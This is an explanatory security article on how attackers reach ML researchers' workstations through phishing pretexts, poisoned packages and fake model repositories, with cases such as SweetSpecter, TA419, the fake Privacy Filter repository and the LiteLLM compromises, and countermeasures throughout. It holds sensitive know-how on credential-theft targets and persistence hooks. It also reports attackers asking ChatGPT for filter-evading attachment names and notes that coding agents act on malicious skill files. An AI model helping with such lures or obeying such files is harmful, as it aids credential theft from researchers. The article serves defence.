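# Initial access and credential theft through machine-learning researchers' workstations and tools

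## The research workstation and the stages of an intrusion

A research workstation is the laptop, desktop or remote development machine on which a machine-learning researcher writes and launches experiments. Researchers install new software on these machines most weeks, much of it written by people they don't know. They also keep credentials on the disk for GPU clusters, private code repositories and storage that holds trained models. An intruder who gets one program running on the workstation may be able to log in to those systems with the stored credentials, without breaking into them separately.

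Attackers already target software developers in general through the packages and tools they use. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists a North Korean group, APT38, that put malicious dependencies into the JavaScript packages Axios and Mastra. It also lists a criminal group, TeamPCP, that attacked PyPI, Docker, npm and the editor VS Code. The entry does not single out machine-learning researchers, but their labs also routinely use PyPI, Docker and VS Code, and a malicious package can affect anyone who installs it.

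### One research day

A researcher who fine-tunes language models starts her morning by signing in through her organisation's single sign-on page, where one login serves many websites. Her browser then holds session cookies, short strings that the sites accept in place of a fresh login. Until they expire, these cookies give access to her mail, chat, cloud console and code host. She next pulls the latest training code with Git. Her credential for this is an access token or an SSH key, which gives access to the private repositories she may read and often lets her push changes to them.

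She starts a notebook server, a program such as Jupyter that runs whatever code a browser page sends it. Jupyter's usual credential is a random token in the web address, and anyone who has the token and can reach the server can run code as her. When an import fails, she installs the missing library from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Installing it requires no credential, but it lets the package's code run with her rights. If she maintains a package herself, her machine may also hold a publishing token, and anyone who has that token can publish a release as her and reach the machines of everyone who installs it.

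Next she downloads a model from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where researchers share models and datasets. She can download public models without logging in, but private ones require a hub token. If the token has write permission, anyone who holds it can also replace files that her colleagues will later download. Meanwhile, her editor runs several extensions under her account, and perhaps an AI coding agent with an API key billed to the lab.

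The researcher's laptop is too weak for the full training run, so she logs in to a GPU cluster over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines. Her SSH private key gives access to her home directory on the cluster, the shared disks with datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), and the scheduler that allocates GPU time. The job she submits sends its progress to an experiment tracker, a web service that stores the settings and results of every run. The job needs a copy of the tracker's API key, so the key is now on both the laptop and the cluster. That key may give access to the whole team's run history. A storage key for saving checkpoints to the cloud is often copied to the cluster too.

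These credentials protect model weights, training code and research methods. A thief can run stolen weights without paying for the training, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them. Training code shows how to make the next model, and an intruder with write access can also tamper with the code. Methods are the hardest to secure because, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, they are spread over code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's knowledge. A few lines of code can reveal a method, so a thief may need only seconds on one laptop. The weights of a large model run to many gigabytes and are seldom stored on the laptop, so a thief who wants them looks for the storage key or the SSH key and can download the weights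 later from somewhere else.

### Initial access, credential access and persistence

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles the ATT&CK catalogue from published reports of real intrusions. The catalogue groups attackers' actions by tactic, meaning the goal or "why" of an action, and lists techniques for achieving each one. Every technique has a number, such as T1552, and a narrower variant, called a sub-technique, adds a suffix, as in T1552.001. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and its section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Three of the 15 tactics matter most for a workstation.

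Initial access is the stage in which the attacker first runs code or logs in inside the target organisation. ATT&CK treats running code as a separate tactic, Execution. The two are hard to separate on a research machine, because the package installer pip can run a package's own build code while installing it.

Credential access is the stage in which the attacker obtains passwords, keys, tokens or sessions that give access to other systems. MITRE adds that legitimate credentials make the intruder harder to detect. The cluster cannot distinguish the intruder from the account's owner if it checks only that the key and account are valid.

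Persistence means any arrangement that preserves an attacker's access after a restart, a clean-up or a password change. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* describes attackers who modify authorized_keys, the file on a server that lists the SSH keys allowed to log in to an account. An attacker who adds one line containing their own key can still log in after the researcher has changed her password and replaced her key.

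### Why one program can read every key

An intruder needs few steps to get from initial access to credential access because any program running under the researcher's account can normally read whatever the researcher can. When a program on Linux opens a file, the kernel compares the user who owns the process with the file's owner and permission settings. By default, it does not check which program is opening the file or whether the user intended it to. The standard advice to make an SSH key readable only by its owner therefore protects the key from other people on a shared server, but not from a poisoned package that the owner runs herself.

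A program can usually steal a researcher's hub token, tracker key and SSH key without administrator rights, because they are stored in her home directory. By contrast, much of what MITRE lists under credential access comes from Windows office networks, where an intruder must first gain high privileges to read password material from system memory. Linux similarly keeps its password hashes in a file that only the root user can read by default.

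The same holds for editor extensions and AI agent "skill" files, which people do not think of as programs. VS Code runs extensions in a separate process, but Datadog Security Labs explain that this process has unrestricted access to the files on the machine. Skill files are plain-language instructions that an AI coding agent can load, and MITRE warns that the agent acts on them with its own permissions. An agent running under the researcher's account has her permissions.

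Some safeguards limit what a program can read. macOS asks for consent before an application reads certain folders, and its Keychain can restrict a stored password to particular applications. A container, a virtual machine or a second user account can give a program access to less of the disk. These boundaries work as long as nobody opens them for convenience. For example, a researcher who mounts her whole home directory into a container so that a job can find its data also gives the job access to any keys stored there.

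### Bearer and device-bound credentials

Whether a copied credential works on another machine depends on its type. A bearer credential is a token, cookie or key file that works for anyone who has a copy, from any machine, because the server checks only the string. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) notes that attackers can in some cases copy cloud credential files and reuse them on another machine. A site issues a session cookie after login, so a thief who steals one does not need the password or the second factor.

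Reinstalling the laptop consequently does nothing about tokens that have already left it. Somebody has to revoke them, service by service.

The private key of a device-bound credential cannot leave a particular chip or hardware key. The server sends a fresh random challenge, the chip signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key. Because the private key is not on the disk and each signature works for only one challenge, a thief who copies the disk's files cannot answer a new challenge.

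Whether an SSH key acts as a bearer credential depends on how the private key is stored. Every SSH login with a key uses a signature made with the private key, so an eavesdropper on the network learns nothing useful. But if the private key is an ordinary file, a thief can copy it and produce signatures on another machine, which makes the key a bearer credential for practical purposes. A passphrase encrypts the file and may delay the thief. Generating the key inside a hardware token leaves no usable file to copy.

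Device binding has limits too. It often covers only the login, after which the website gives the browser an ordinary cookie. MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* therefore recommends that services also accept logins only from enrolled devices, so that a stolen session fails on the thief's machine. Malicious code on the researcher's machine may not need to copy her keys, because it can request signatures from the chip or from the SSH agent, the background program that holds her private keys and signs login requests with them. Still, that attacker has to work through her machine while it is on, and a hardware key that requires a touch for every signature makes even this harder.

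### Research tooling on the ATT&CK map

The table matches the tools of the research day to ATT&CK techniques, with one countermeasure for each.

| Research tool or habit | ATT&CK technique | Tactic | A first countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, chat and messages from strangers | Phishing, T1566 | Initial Access | Sender authentication for mail; user training |
| Python packages, editor project files, agent skills | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools, T1195.001 | Initial Access | Fixed versions from an internal, checked repository |
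| Notebook server or cluster dashboard open to the network | External Remote Services, T1133 | Initial Access, Persistence | Strong authentication; no direct exposure |
| Configuration files with hub, tracker or cloud tokens | Credentials In Files, T1552.001 | Credential Access | Regular searches for stored secrets, then removal |
| SSH key files | Private Keys, T1552.004 | Credential Access | Keys that live in hardware |
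| Browser sessions at the code host, hub or cloud console | Steal Web Session Cookie, T1539 | Credential Access | Logins from enrolled devices only |
| API tokens of research services | Steal Application Access Token, T1528 | Credential Access | Short-lived tokens with narrow rights |
| A running SSH agent or an open SSH connection | SSH Hijacking, T1563.001 | Lateral Movement | No agent forwarding unless a task needs it |
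| The authorized_keys file on a cluster | SSH Authorized Keys, T1098.004 | Persistence | Regular comparison with a list of approved keys |
| Editor extensions | IDE Extensions, T1176.002 | Persistence | An allow list of extensions |
| The editor's remote-development tunnel | IDE Tunneling, T1219.001 | Command and Control | Tunnels for approved organisation accounts only |
| Files that Python runs at every start | Python Startup Hooks, T1546.018 | Persistence | Alerts on changes to these files |

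The rows for software dependencies, credentials in files and startup hooks match the catalogue as of version 20. The other names and numbers come from earlier versions, and a team that builds alerts on them should look them up again, because MITRE renames and moves entries. For example, *TA0003 Persistence Mappings*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE, lists T1176 as "Browser Extensions", but MITRE's *Software Extensions* (2025) has widened T1176 to include editor extensions. MITRE also changes tactics. Its *Updates* (2026) for April split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so a mapping that still has a Defense Evasion column is out of date.

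Some rows fit only by analogy. For services that need no login, the text of T1133 in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1133 External Remote Services* gives container tools such as the Docker API and the Kubernetes dashboard as examples. Microsoft's *Exposed sensitive interfaces* files Kubeflow, a machine-learning platform, under the same number, and a Jupyter server without a password is the same kind of mistake. Model files are a worse fit. Some formats can run code when a program loads them, yet the entry for T1195.001 speaks of packages, build pipelines, editor files and agent skills and never mentions models. (MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.)

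Other rows list a technique under one tactic, though it can serve several. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) treats an editor tunnel as a channel for controlling a machine, but also notes that attackers can set the editor to start automatically and reopen the tunnel, which is persistence. An editor extension counts as persistence because it runs every time the editor starts. It may also have given the attacker initial access, and it can read the key files.

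The stages fit these intrusions worst on timing, because a sequence suggests pauses in which a defender might notice something and step in. A single malicious package can run on installation or import, read the credential files, send them out and leave a startup file behind within seconds. Mini Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program from 2026, is listed in the ATT&CK entries for all three stages. It publishes infected versions of its victims' packages, collects credentials from well-known file locations and, according to MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* (2025), uses Python's startup files. The stages then repeat, because publishing through one victim's account gives it initial access to the next. TeamPCP's credential stealer checks more than 50 file paths, according to MITRE, and also persists through startup files. Poisoned releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models,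 brought this pattern into machine-learning code.

A credential-theft alert is then likely to arrive after the loss. Defenders can still use it to identify which tokens to revoke. To prevent the loss, they have to act in advance, either by controlling which versions of the package reach the machine or by making sure that the files on its disk are of little use to anyone who copies them.

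## Phishing and false pretexts aimed at machine-learning researchers

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a malicious file, running malicious code or logging in on a fake page. The pretext is the story that makes the request look reasonable. Pretexts for researchers are easy to invent because researchers regularly answer strangers' questions about their methods, review manuscripts and read student applications, and they try out code published only the day before. Their papers also list their names, topics and often email addresses, which an attacker can use to tailor the story.

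A pretext can give an attacker initial access through a malicious file or a false login screen, and the University of Michigan's *Threat Actors Targeting Researchers and Academics* warns staff about both. The table shows when the attacker gets in under each pretext. A countermeasure has to work by that point.

| Pretext | What the target does | When the attacker gets in | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
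| A user needs help with a product | Opens an attached archive and the file inside | When she opens the file | A mail filter that rejects shortcuts and programs inside archives |
| An expert proposes a collaboration | Replies, follows a link and signs in to see a document | When she completes the login | Passkeys; a check with the supposed sender through another channel |
| A student applies for a position | Opens a CV | When she opens the supposed document | An application form that accepts only PDF files |
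| A library or journal sends a report on a manuscript | Downloads and opens the report | When she opens the file | Logging in to the journal's own site to fetch it |
| A conference contact follows up | Opens a shared document and follows its instructions | When she runs the command or installer it offers | Stopping at any document that asks her to run something |
| A new model appears on a hub | Clones the repository and runs its start script | When the script starts | A first run in a virtual machine without credentials |
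| A recruiter sets a coding test | Clones a project, then opens or runs it | When she opens, installs or runs the project | A disposable machine without credentials |

### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI

In May 2024, a group that security researchers call SweetSpecter emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). The attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a Windows shortcut file. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a Word document listing apparent ChatGPT error messages while decrypting and starting SugarGh0st RAT in the background. A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets its operator control a machine from elsewhere. This one could run commands, take screenshots and copy data out, and Proofpoint's *Security Brief* adds that it recorded keystrokes.

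Proofpoint, an email security company, counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom seemed to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. It did not name the organisation, but its list of malicious files includes the same "some problems.zip", and OpenAI's account of the phishing campaign shows a copy of the email that Proofpoint supplied.

OpenAI's existing security controls blocked the emails to work addresses before they reached anyone's inbox, though OpenAI does not say which control did this. It learned of the campaign from an outside tip and then contacted the employees it believed SweetSpecter had targeted. SweetSpecter had also written to personal email accounts, and OpenAI does not say what happened to those messages. A company's mail filter does not check a private mailbox, which a researcher may well read on the laptop that holds her cluster keys. Keeping private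 mail off research machines would close this gap, as would application control, which stops unapproved programs wherever they came from.

SugarGh0st is fairly ordinary malware, customised from an older trojan that Chinese-speaking groups typically use, and the sender wrote from a free email account. Proofpoint found the choice of targets more notable. The sender referred to a specific AI tool and showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel", so Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Proofpoint could not link the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

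OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure. Their users had asked for attachment names that filters would be less likely to block, and for variations of a job recruitment message.

### Approaches from supposed colleagues

TA419, a China-aligned group, sends a first email with nothing malicious for a mail filter to find, whereas SweetSpecter's first email carried the malicious file. In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted an analyst's feedback on the military use of Claude. In July, it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science office, and invited AI policy experts to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". In that campaign, it sent a link only to people who replied, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026),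 which cites Proofpoint's research.

The link led to an imitation of a shared OneDrive folder. Clicking a document opened a false login window, which passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers. Microsoft would then accept the password and one-time code and return a session cookie, which the attackers could keep. A one-time code does not help against this method, because the victim types it into the false window.

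TA419's known targets worked on subjects such as regulation and export controls, not as machine-learning staff, and apparently numbered fewer than ten in the latest campaign, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*. Proofpoint interpreted the pattern as a sign of interest in American policymaking, beyond any attempt to steal technology. Still, the method would work on a researcher whose lab relies on passwords and one-time codes, and Proofpoint expects the group to keep impersonating real experts, as ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports.

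Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* reports that Proofpoint recommends passkeys. A passkey is a login key that the browser will use only on the website it was created for, so a fake page cannot obtain a valid login with it. Passkeys do not stop device-code phishing, in which the victim approves the attacker's login on the genuine site. Proofpoint also advises people to verify unexpected approaches through another channel. One target, the former White House official Alex Engler, became suspicious because of small inconsistencies in the email and asked other people in his field about it.

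Other groups have approached academics with similar pretexts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TA415, also China-aligned, sent lures about US-China economic policy to think tanks and academic organisations in July and August 2025 and used VS Code's remote tunnels.

Some impostors get code and documents by asking for them, without a stolen login or malware. According to federal court documents that UT RSOC's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026) summarises, Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, ran such an operation from 2017 to 2021. NASA scientists, Air Force engineers and university researchers received emails that seemed to come from colleagues and asked for software, source code or technical documents. Many replied. Endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious activity on a machine, has little to detect when a researcher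 attaches her own code to an email. A lab can reduce this risk by sharing unreleased code only through repositories where it has to approve each reader.

### Student applications, manuscripts and conferences

Cyber Security News reported a 2026 campaign that used a fake application from a recent graduate of the Beijing Institute of Technology seeking research work in electrical engineering, energy systems and applied AI. The ZIP archive contained a Windows program named to look like a document. Windows hides the extensions of known file types by default, according to GÉANT's *Hackers Use Fake Student Resume to Secretly Install Malware on Researchers’ Computers*, so the recipient may not notice that the CV is a program. Opening it displayed a genuine Word document while installing a remote-access tool. Judging by the application's text, the likely targets were professors and laboratory staff.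 Applied AI was only one of the three fields, so the campaign is better evidence of a threat to academic researchers in general than to AI laboratories.

There is less evidence of phishing through paper review. In the closest case, attackers sent emails in the name of eLibrary, a scientific library, to Russian political scientists and other scholars. Paubox's *Phishing campaign targets Russian researchers using Chrome exploit tactics* describes how the emails directed recipients to fake plagiarism reports on the attackers' servers. A fake review request in the name of a machine-learning conference could work the same way, since reviewers expect to download a manuscript and sometimes an archive of code.

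Attackers have also imitated conference invitations. Cisco's Talos researchers first noticed one espionage campaign in March 2026, when it was targeting Taiwan's academic and policy community. Its lures across Asia included fake invitations to real events, according to *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026).

Attackers can also use a recent conference as a pretext. After the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2026, someone posing as an executive of the news site CoinDesk asked a researcher at the security company Huntress for help with another event. A shared Google document asked for an "encryption key", and the key appeared to fail. The document then offered instructions and a download, both of which would have run malicious code. ITPro's *Be careful who you talk to at conferences* reports that the researcher recognised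 the scam and played along to study it. The targets were security specialists, who are presumably harder to fool than most people.

### The false OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation of it on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. The instructions differed in one place, where they told users to clone the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

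The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. A researcher who took the ranking as a sign of quality was probably relying on activity the attacker had generated.

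TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless described malware that had reached more than 240,000 computers. That figure counts downloads, and even a genuine download infected nobody until someone ran the code. HiddenLayer tells people to treat a Windows machine as compromised if they ran start.bat, loader.py or any other file from the repository on it. Loading the model in the usual way was probably not enough to infect a machine. Hive Security notes that the standard loading command does not run a repository's Python code unless the user sets the trust_remote_code option. HiddenLayer also does not describe any model file in this case that would run code when loaded.

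The loader printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository, and a scan of the repository would not have found the final program. On Linux and macOS the command failed silently. On Windows it led to a request for administrator rights and then to an infostealer, a program that copies credentials and sends them to the attacker. The infostealer took browsers' saved passwords and session cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. Text inside the program also lists SSH and VPN files as targets.

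HiddenLayer's list does not include tokens for model hubs or experiment trackers, which suggests that the attacker used a general-purpose infostealer and adapted only the lure to machine learning. A stolen browser session could still have given the attacker access to the victim's hub account. HiddenLayer advises victims to wipe the machine without first logging in to anything from it, and to replace every credential stored on it.

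The company also found six repositories from 24 April with a nearly identical loader and names based on models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Users who followed the link on the developer's own website would have reached the genuine repository. Running an unfamiliar model's start script in a virtual machine without credentials or access to the home directory limits what the script can steal.

### Recruiters' coding tests

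Programmers expect recruiters to send them a project and ask them to run it. North Korean groups exploit this expectation in a long-running campaign that security companies call Contagious Interview. The attackers often create a company page on LinkedIn and a matching GitHub account, and they take candidates through a fake interview process, according to Sophos' *NICKEL ALLEY strategy*. The candidate then clones a repository and runs it. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) observes that initial access, execution and credential theft happen in a single interaction, so defenders have no more time to react than with a malicious package.

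Sometimes the malicious code starts before the candidate runs the project. The test repositories can contain malicious task files for VS Code, according to VPN Central's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories*, which reports on research by Trend Micro. VS Code can run such a task when the candidate opens the folder and agrees to trust it. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* also found that infected developers' repositories pass the malware on to other people. SC Media describes a similar group that emailed candidates in the name of invented start-ups. On macOS, that group's malware restarted whenever the victim opened VS Code or Cursor, another code editor.

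Mirage Kitten, a group with links to Iran, told candidates not to use AI in its fake job test. The researchers who studied the test believe the rule was meant to keep AI assistants from spotting the malware, according to Security Affairs' *Iran-linked APT Mirage Kitten Uses Fake Job Tests to Spread Malware*. The attackers put the malicious package inside the project instead of publishing it online, so a company that checks only packages from public registries would have missed it. The malware also runs on Linux and macOS, whereas SugarGh0st and the false Privacy Filter worked only on Windows.

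Nearly all of this evidence concerns software developers in general, and many of the attackers were after cryptocurrency. PCrisk's *Fake Next.js Interview Turns Into Machine Compromise* describes the malicious tests that Microsoft analysed in February 2026, which used Next.js, a framework for websites. Few machine-learning researchers would apply for a job that used it. But Slashdot's *Fake Job Recruiters Hid Malware In Developer Coding Challenges* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found variants in another campaign that used Python, the main language of machine learning. Munene's *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs* reports at least 3,136 targeted internet addresses with ties to AI, cryptocurrency and finance firms, but these are not confirmed victims, and the figure does not separate the AI firms from the rest.

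A candidate may not want to ask her employer's security team about a coding test, because that would reveal she is looking for another job. She then has to judge the code alone, perhaps on her work laptop. VPN Central advises running such code in a disposable environment, never on a personal or production machine. An employer could offer disposable environments to all staff for any unfamiliar code, without asking what the code is for.

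### How much awareness training helps

Many organisations train their staff to recognise phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested whether such training works at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, using ten lures. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email immediately saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to that email. The control group saw only an error page.

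The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. After adjusting for the lure, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to about 14%. The effect is probably real, but the choice of lure mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once. The separate yearly security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had taken it long before.

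One reason may be that few people read the training. Users left the page within a minute in over three quarters of the sessions and completed only 24% of them. In the interactive groups, people who completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than those who had not. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed static training showed no similar improvement.

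Machine-learning researchers may be better than hospital staff at spotting a false password notice. That skill would help less against a student's CV or a coding test, because such requests are a normal part of their work. The trial also counted clicks on a link in a single email, so it did not measure responses to an approach like TA419's, whose first message contains no link.

A small improvement from training also does little against a campaign that needs only one mistake. If an attacker writes to ten researchers and each has an independent 10% chance of falling for the lure, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the group's chance is still 58%. Training may be more useful if it teaches people where to report a strange message, because a single early report lets the security team warn the other nine.

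## Package installation and model loading as ways in

An attacker who controls a project's releases can put malicious code in the genuine package, so a researcher can run that code by installing it from the official registry. Unlike phishing, this attack does not require the target to believe a false story. Loading some model files can also run an attacker's code.

### When a package runs its code

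A package can run code while it is being installed. PyPI distributes packages as wheels and source distributions. A wheel is a ready-built archive, and pip only copies its files into place. Pip has to build a source distribution first, which means running build code that the package's author wrote. This can happen even when pip is only checking the package's dependencies. Researchers can set pip to accept only wheels, which removes the risk at installation, but they then can't install packages that are available only as source, as research code often is.

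Code in a wheel usually doesn't run until a program imports it. Python then executes the imported module's file from top to bottom, so malicious lines can run before the program calls any function. A poisoned release of Mistral AI's Python library, mistralai 2.4.6, worked this way in May 2026. LiteLLM (2026) told its users that the malware could not have run through LiteLLM, which never imports that library.

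A wheel can also install a startup file that Python runs every time it starts in that environment. Because pip is a Python program, even uninstalling the package with pip can start the malware again. The security company StepSecurity therefore told people who had installed a poisoned Microsoft package in November 2026 to isolate the machine before running Python or pip, as Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports.

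### Why research installs are exposed

The command "pip install litellm" names no version, so pip normally fetches the newest one. A loose requirement such as "1.26 or later" has the same effect. A poisoned release therefore reaches new installations within minutes. Updating again doesn't reliably fix the problem. In December 2024, attackers hid a cryptocurrency miner in versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. The company released 8.3.43 as the clean version, but users soon reported that 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were malicious too, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

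Many packages on a research machine are transitive dependencies, meaning that the researcher didn't choose them but other packages require them. For example, a researcher might install an agent framework that requires LiteLLM, which in turn requires further packages. Even if she pins the framework's version, pip can still choose the newest LiteLLM if the framework accepts any version of it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed agent frameworks and orchestration tools among the ways its compromised versions could have reached people who had not chosen to install LiteLLM.

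A lock file covers this case because it records the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones. It can also record a hash (a fingerprint) of each file, and pip then rejects any file that doesn't match. A lock file written before the attack on the Microsoft package would have kept installing the old version, and only someone who updated the file during the attack would have recorded a bad one. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that lock files would not have protected the package's users, because the bad versions came from the genuine publisher.

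Researchers also have reasons to avoid fixed versions. They use nightly builds, development versions that a project publishes every day, to get support for a new GPU or a bug fix weeks before the next release. Nobody outside the project has had much time to examine a build that is a few hours old, and a release-age delay would block it.

A paper's code is often available only on GitHub, with instructions to install it from there. Unless the reader specifies a commit, pip downloads whatever is on the main branch at that moment and runs its build code, and no package registry can quarantine a bad version first. Installing from GitHub is sometimes safer, however. In March 2026, attackers poisoned only the PyPI copies of LiteLLM, so people who installed it from GitHub were unaffected.

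### Dependency confusion and the PyTorch nightly build of 2022

Dependency confusion exploits how an installer chooses between two package indexes. Suppose an organisation keeps a package on its own index, and nobody has registered the package's name on PyPI. An attacker can register the name there and upload a malicious package with a very high version number. If a user's pip searches both indexes, it gives neither priority and normally installs the highest version, which is the attacker's. Security researcher Alex Birsan published the method in February 2021, after using it to run harmless test code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft.

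The Linux nightly builds of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, depended on a package named torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own index. The recommended install command also searched PyPI, where somebody had uploaded a malicious package with the same name. People who installed the nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 could receive the malicious package instead of the real one.

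According to PyTorch's notice, the malicious program read environment variables, the Git configuration, the contents of the SSH folder and up to 1,000 other files from the home directory. It sent them out in DNS queries (lookups that translate internet names into addresses), which firewalls usually let through. The program ran only if somebody imported the triton module, so installing the nightly build did not by itself expose the files. Stable releases of PyTorch did not use the package.

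PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder under the old name on PyPI. An organisation can also register placeholders for its internal package names, but a more general fix is to restrict pip to one index, so that it never selects between packages with the same name on different indexes.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models, so a machine that runs it often holds keys for several AI providers. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments.

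TeamPCP apparently reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier intrusion on 1 March and then replaced its credentials over a few days. Aqua says the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

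On 19 March, the group published a poisoned Trivy release. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. A tag is a movable label, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the attackers pointed the tags at the malicious release. A project that had fixed its Trivy version by tag could still receive the malware. A commit hash would have been safer, because an attacker cannot make it refer to different code.

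The poisoned scanner collected credentials from the build systems that ran it. In its notice, LiteLLM describes this theft as the likely but unproven way it lost control of its publishing account. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 soon after, according to Dholakia and Jaff (2026) in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

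In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy component. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so any Python program could set it off. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists what the malware collected:

- SSH keys and command histories
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds
- Kubernetes secrets, which can give access to a whole cluster
- database passwords and files of environment settings
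- cryptocurrency wallets and the private keys of web servers

ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware also tried to spread from the first machine to every node of a Kubernetes cluster and to install a lasting backdoor. In a lab, one researcher's installation could therefore have endangered the machines her colleagues train on.

After his computer stopped responding, Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, traced the problem to the new LiteLLM package and published his findings, which reached Reddit and Hacker News within an hour. Snyk explains that the startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the same file and launched another, until the machine had no memory left. The attackers had not intended this. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the crash happened inside Cursor.

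The 40 minutes therefore depended a good deal on luck. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file and would not have caused this loop, so a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and began signing its container images. On 21 October, that system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

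The attack stemmed from a mistake on 27 May, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform for running AI agents. The team removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports this explanation from LiteLLM's analysis of 23 October. LiteLLM had first suspected that the attacker used a software vulnerability.

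The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) describes the remaining steps from the same analysis. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to log in to the agent platform. The platform needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given it one that belonged to the organisation's owner and had full access to every repository. The attacker used the stolen token to start build jobs that sent out more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

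LiteLLM had required approval from an account tied to a particular device, which might still have stopped the release. Earlier that week, however, it had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The new rule protected against one dishonest or careless engineer, but the attacker had stolen tokens from two, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

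The signature did not help users either, because it shows which release system produced a file, and the genuine system had produced this one. Comparing the release with the public source code would have been more useful. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that no public commit contained the files that the release added. The two March versions also contained code that was missing from GitHub. Few researchers would make this comparison by hand, but a team that checks packages for a whole lab could automate it.

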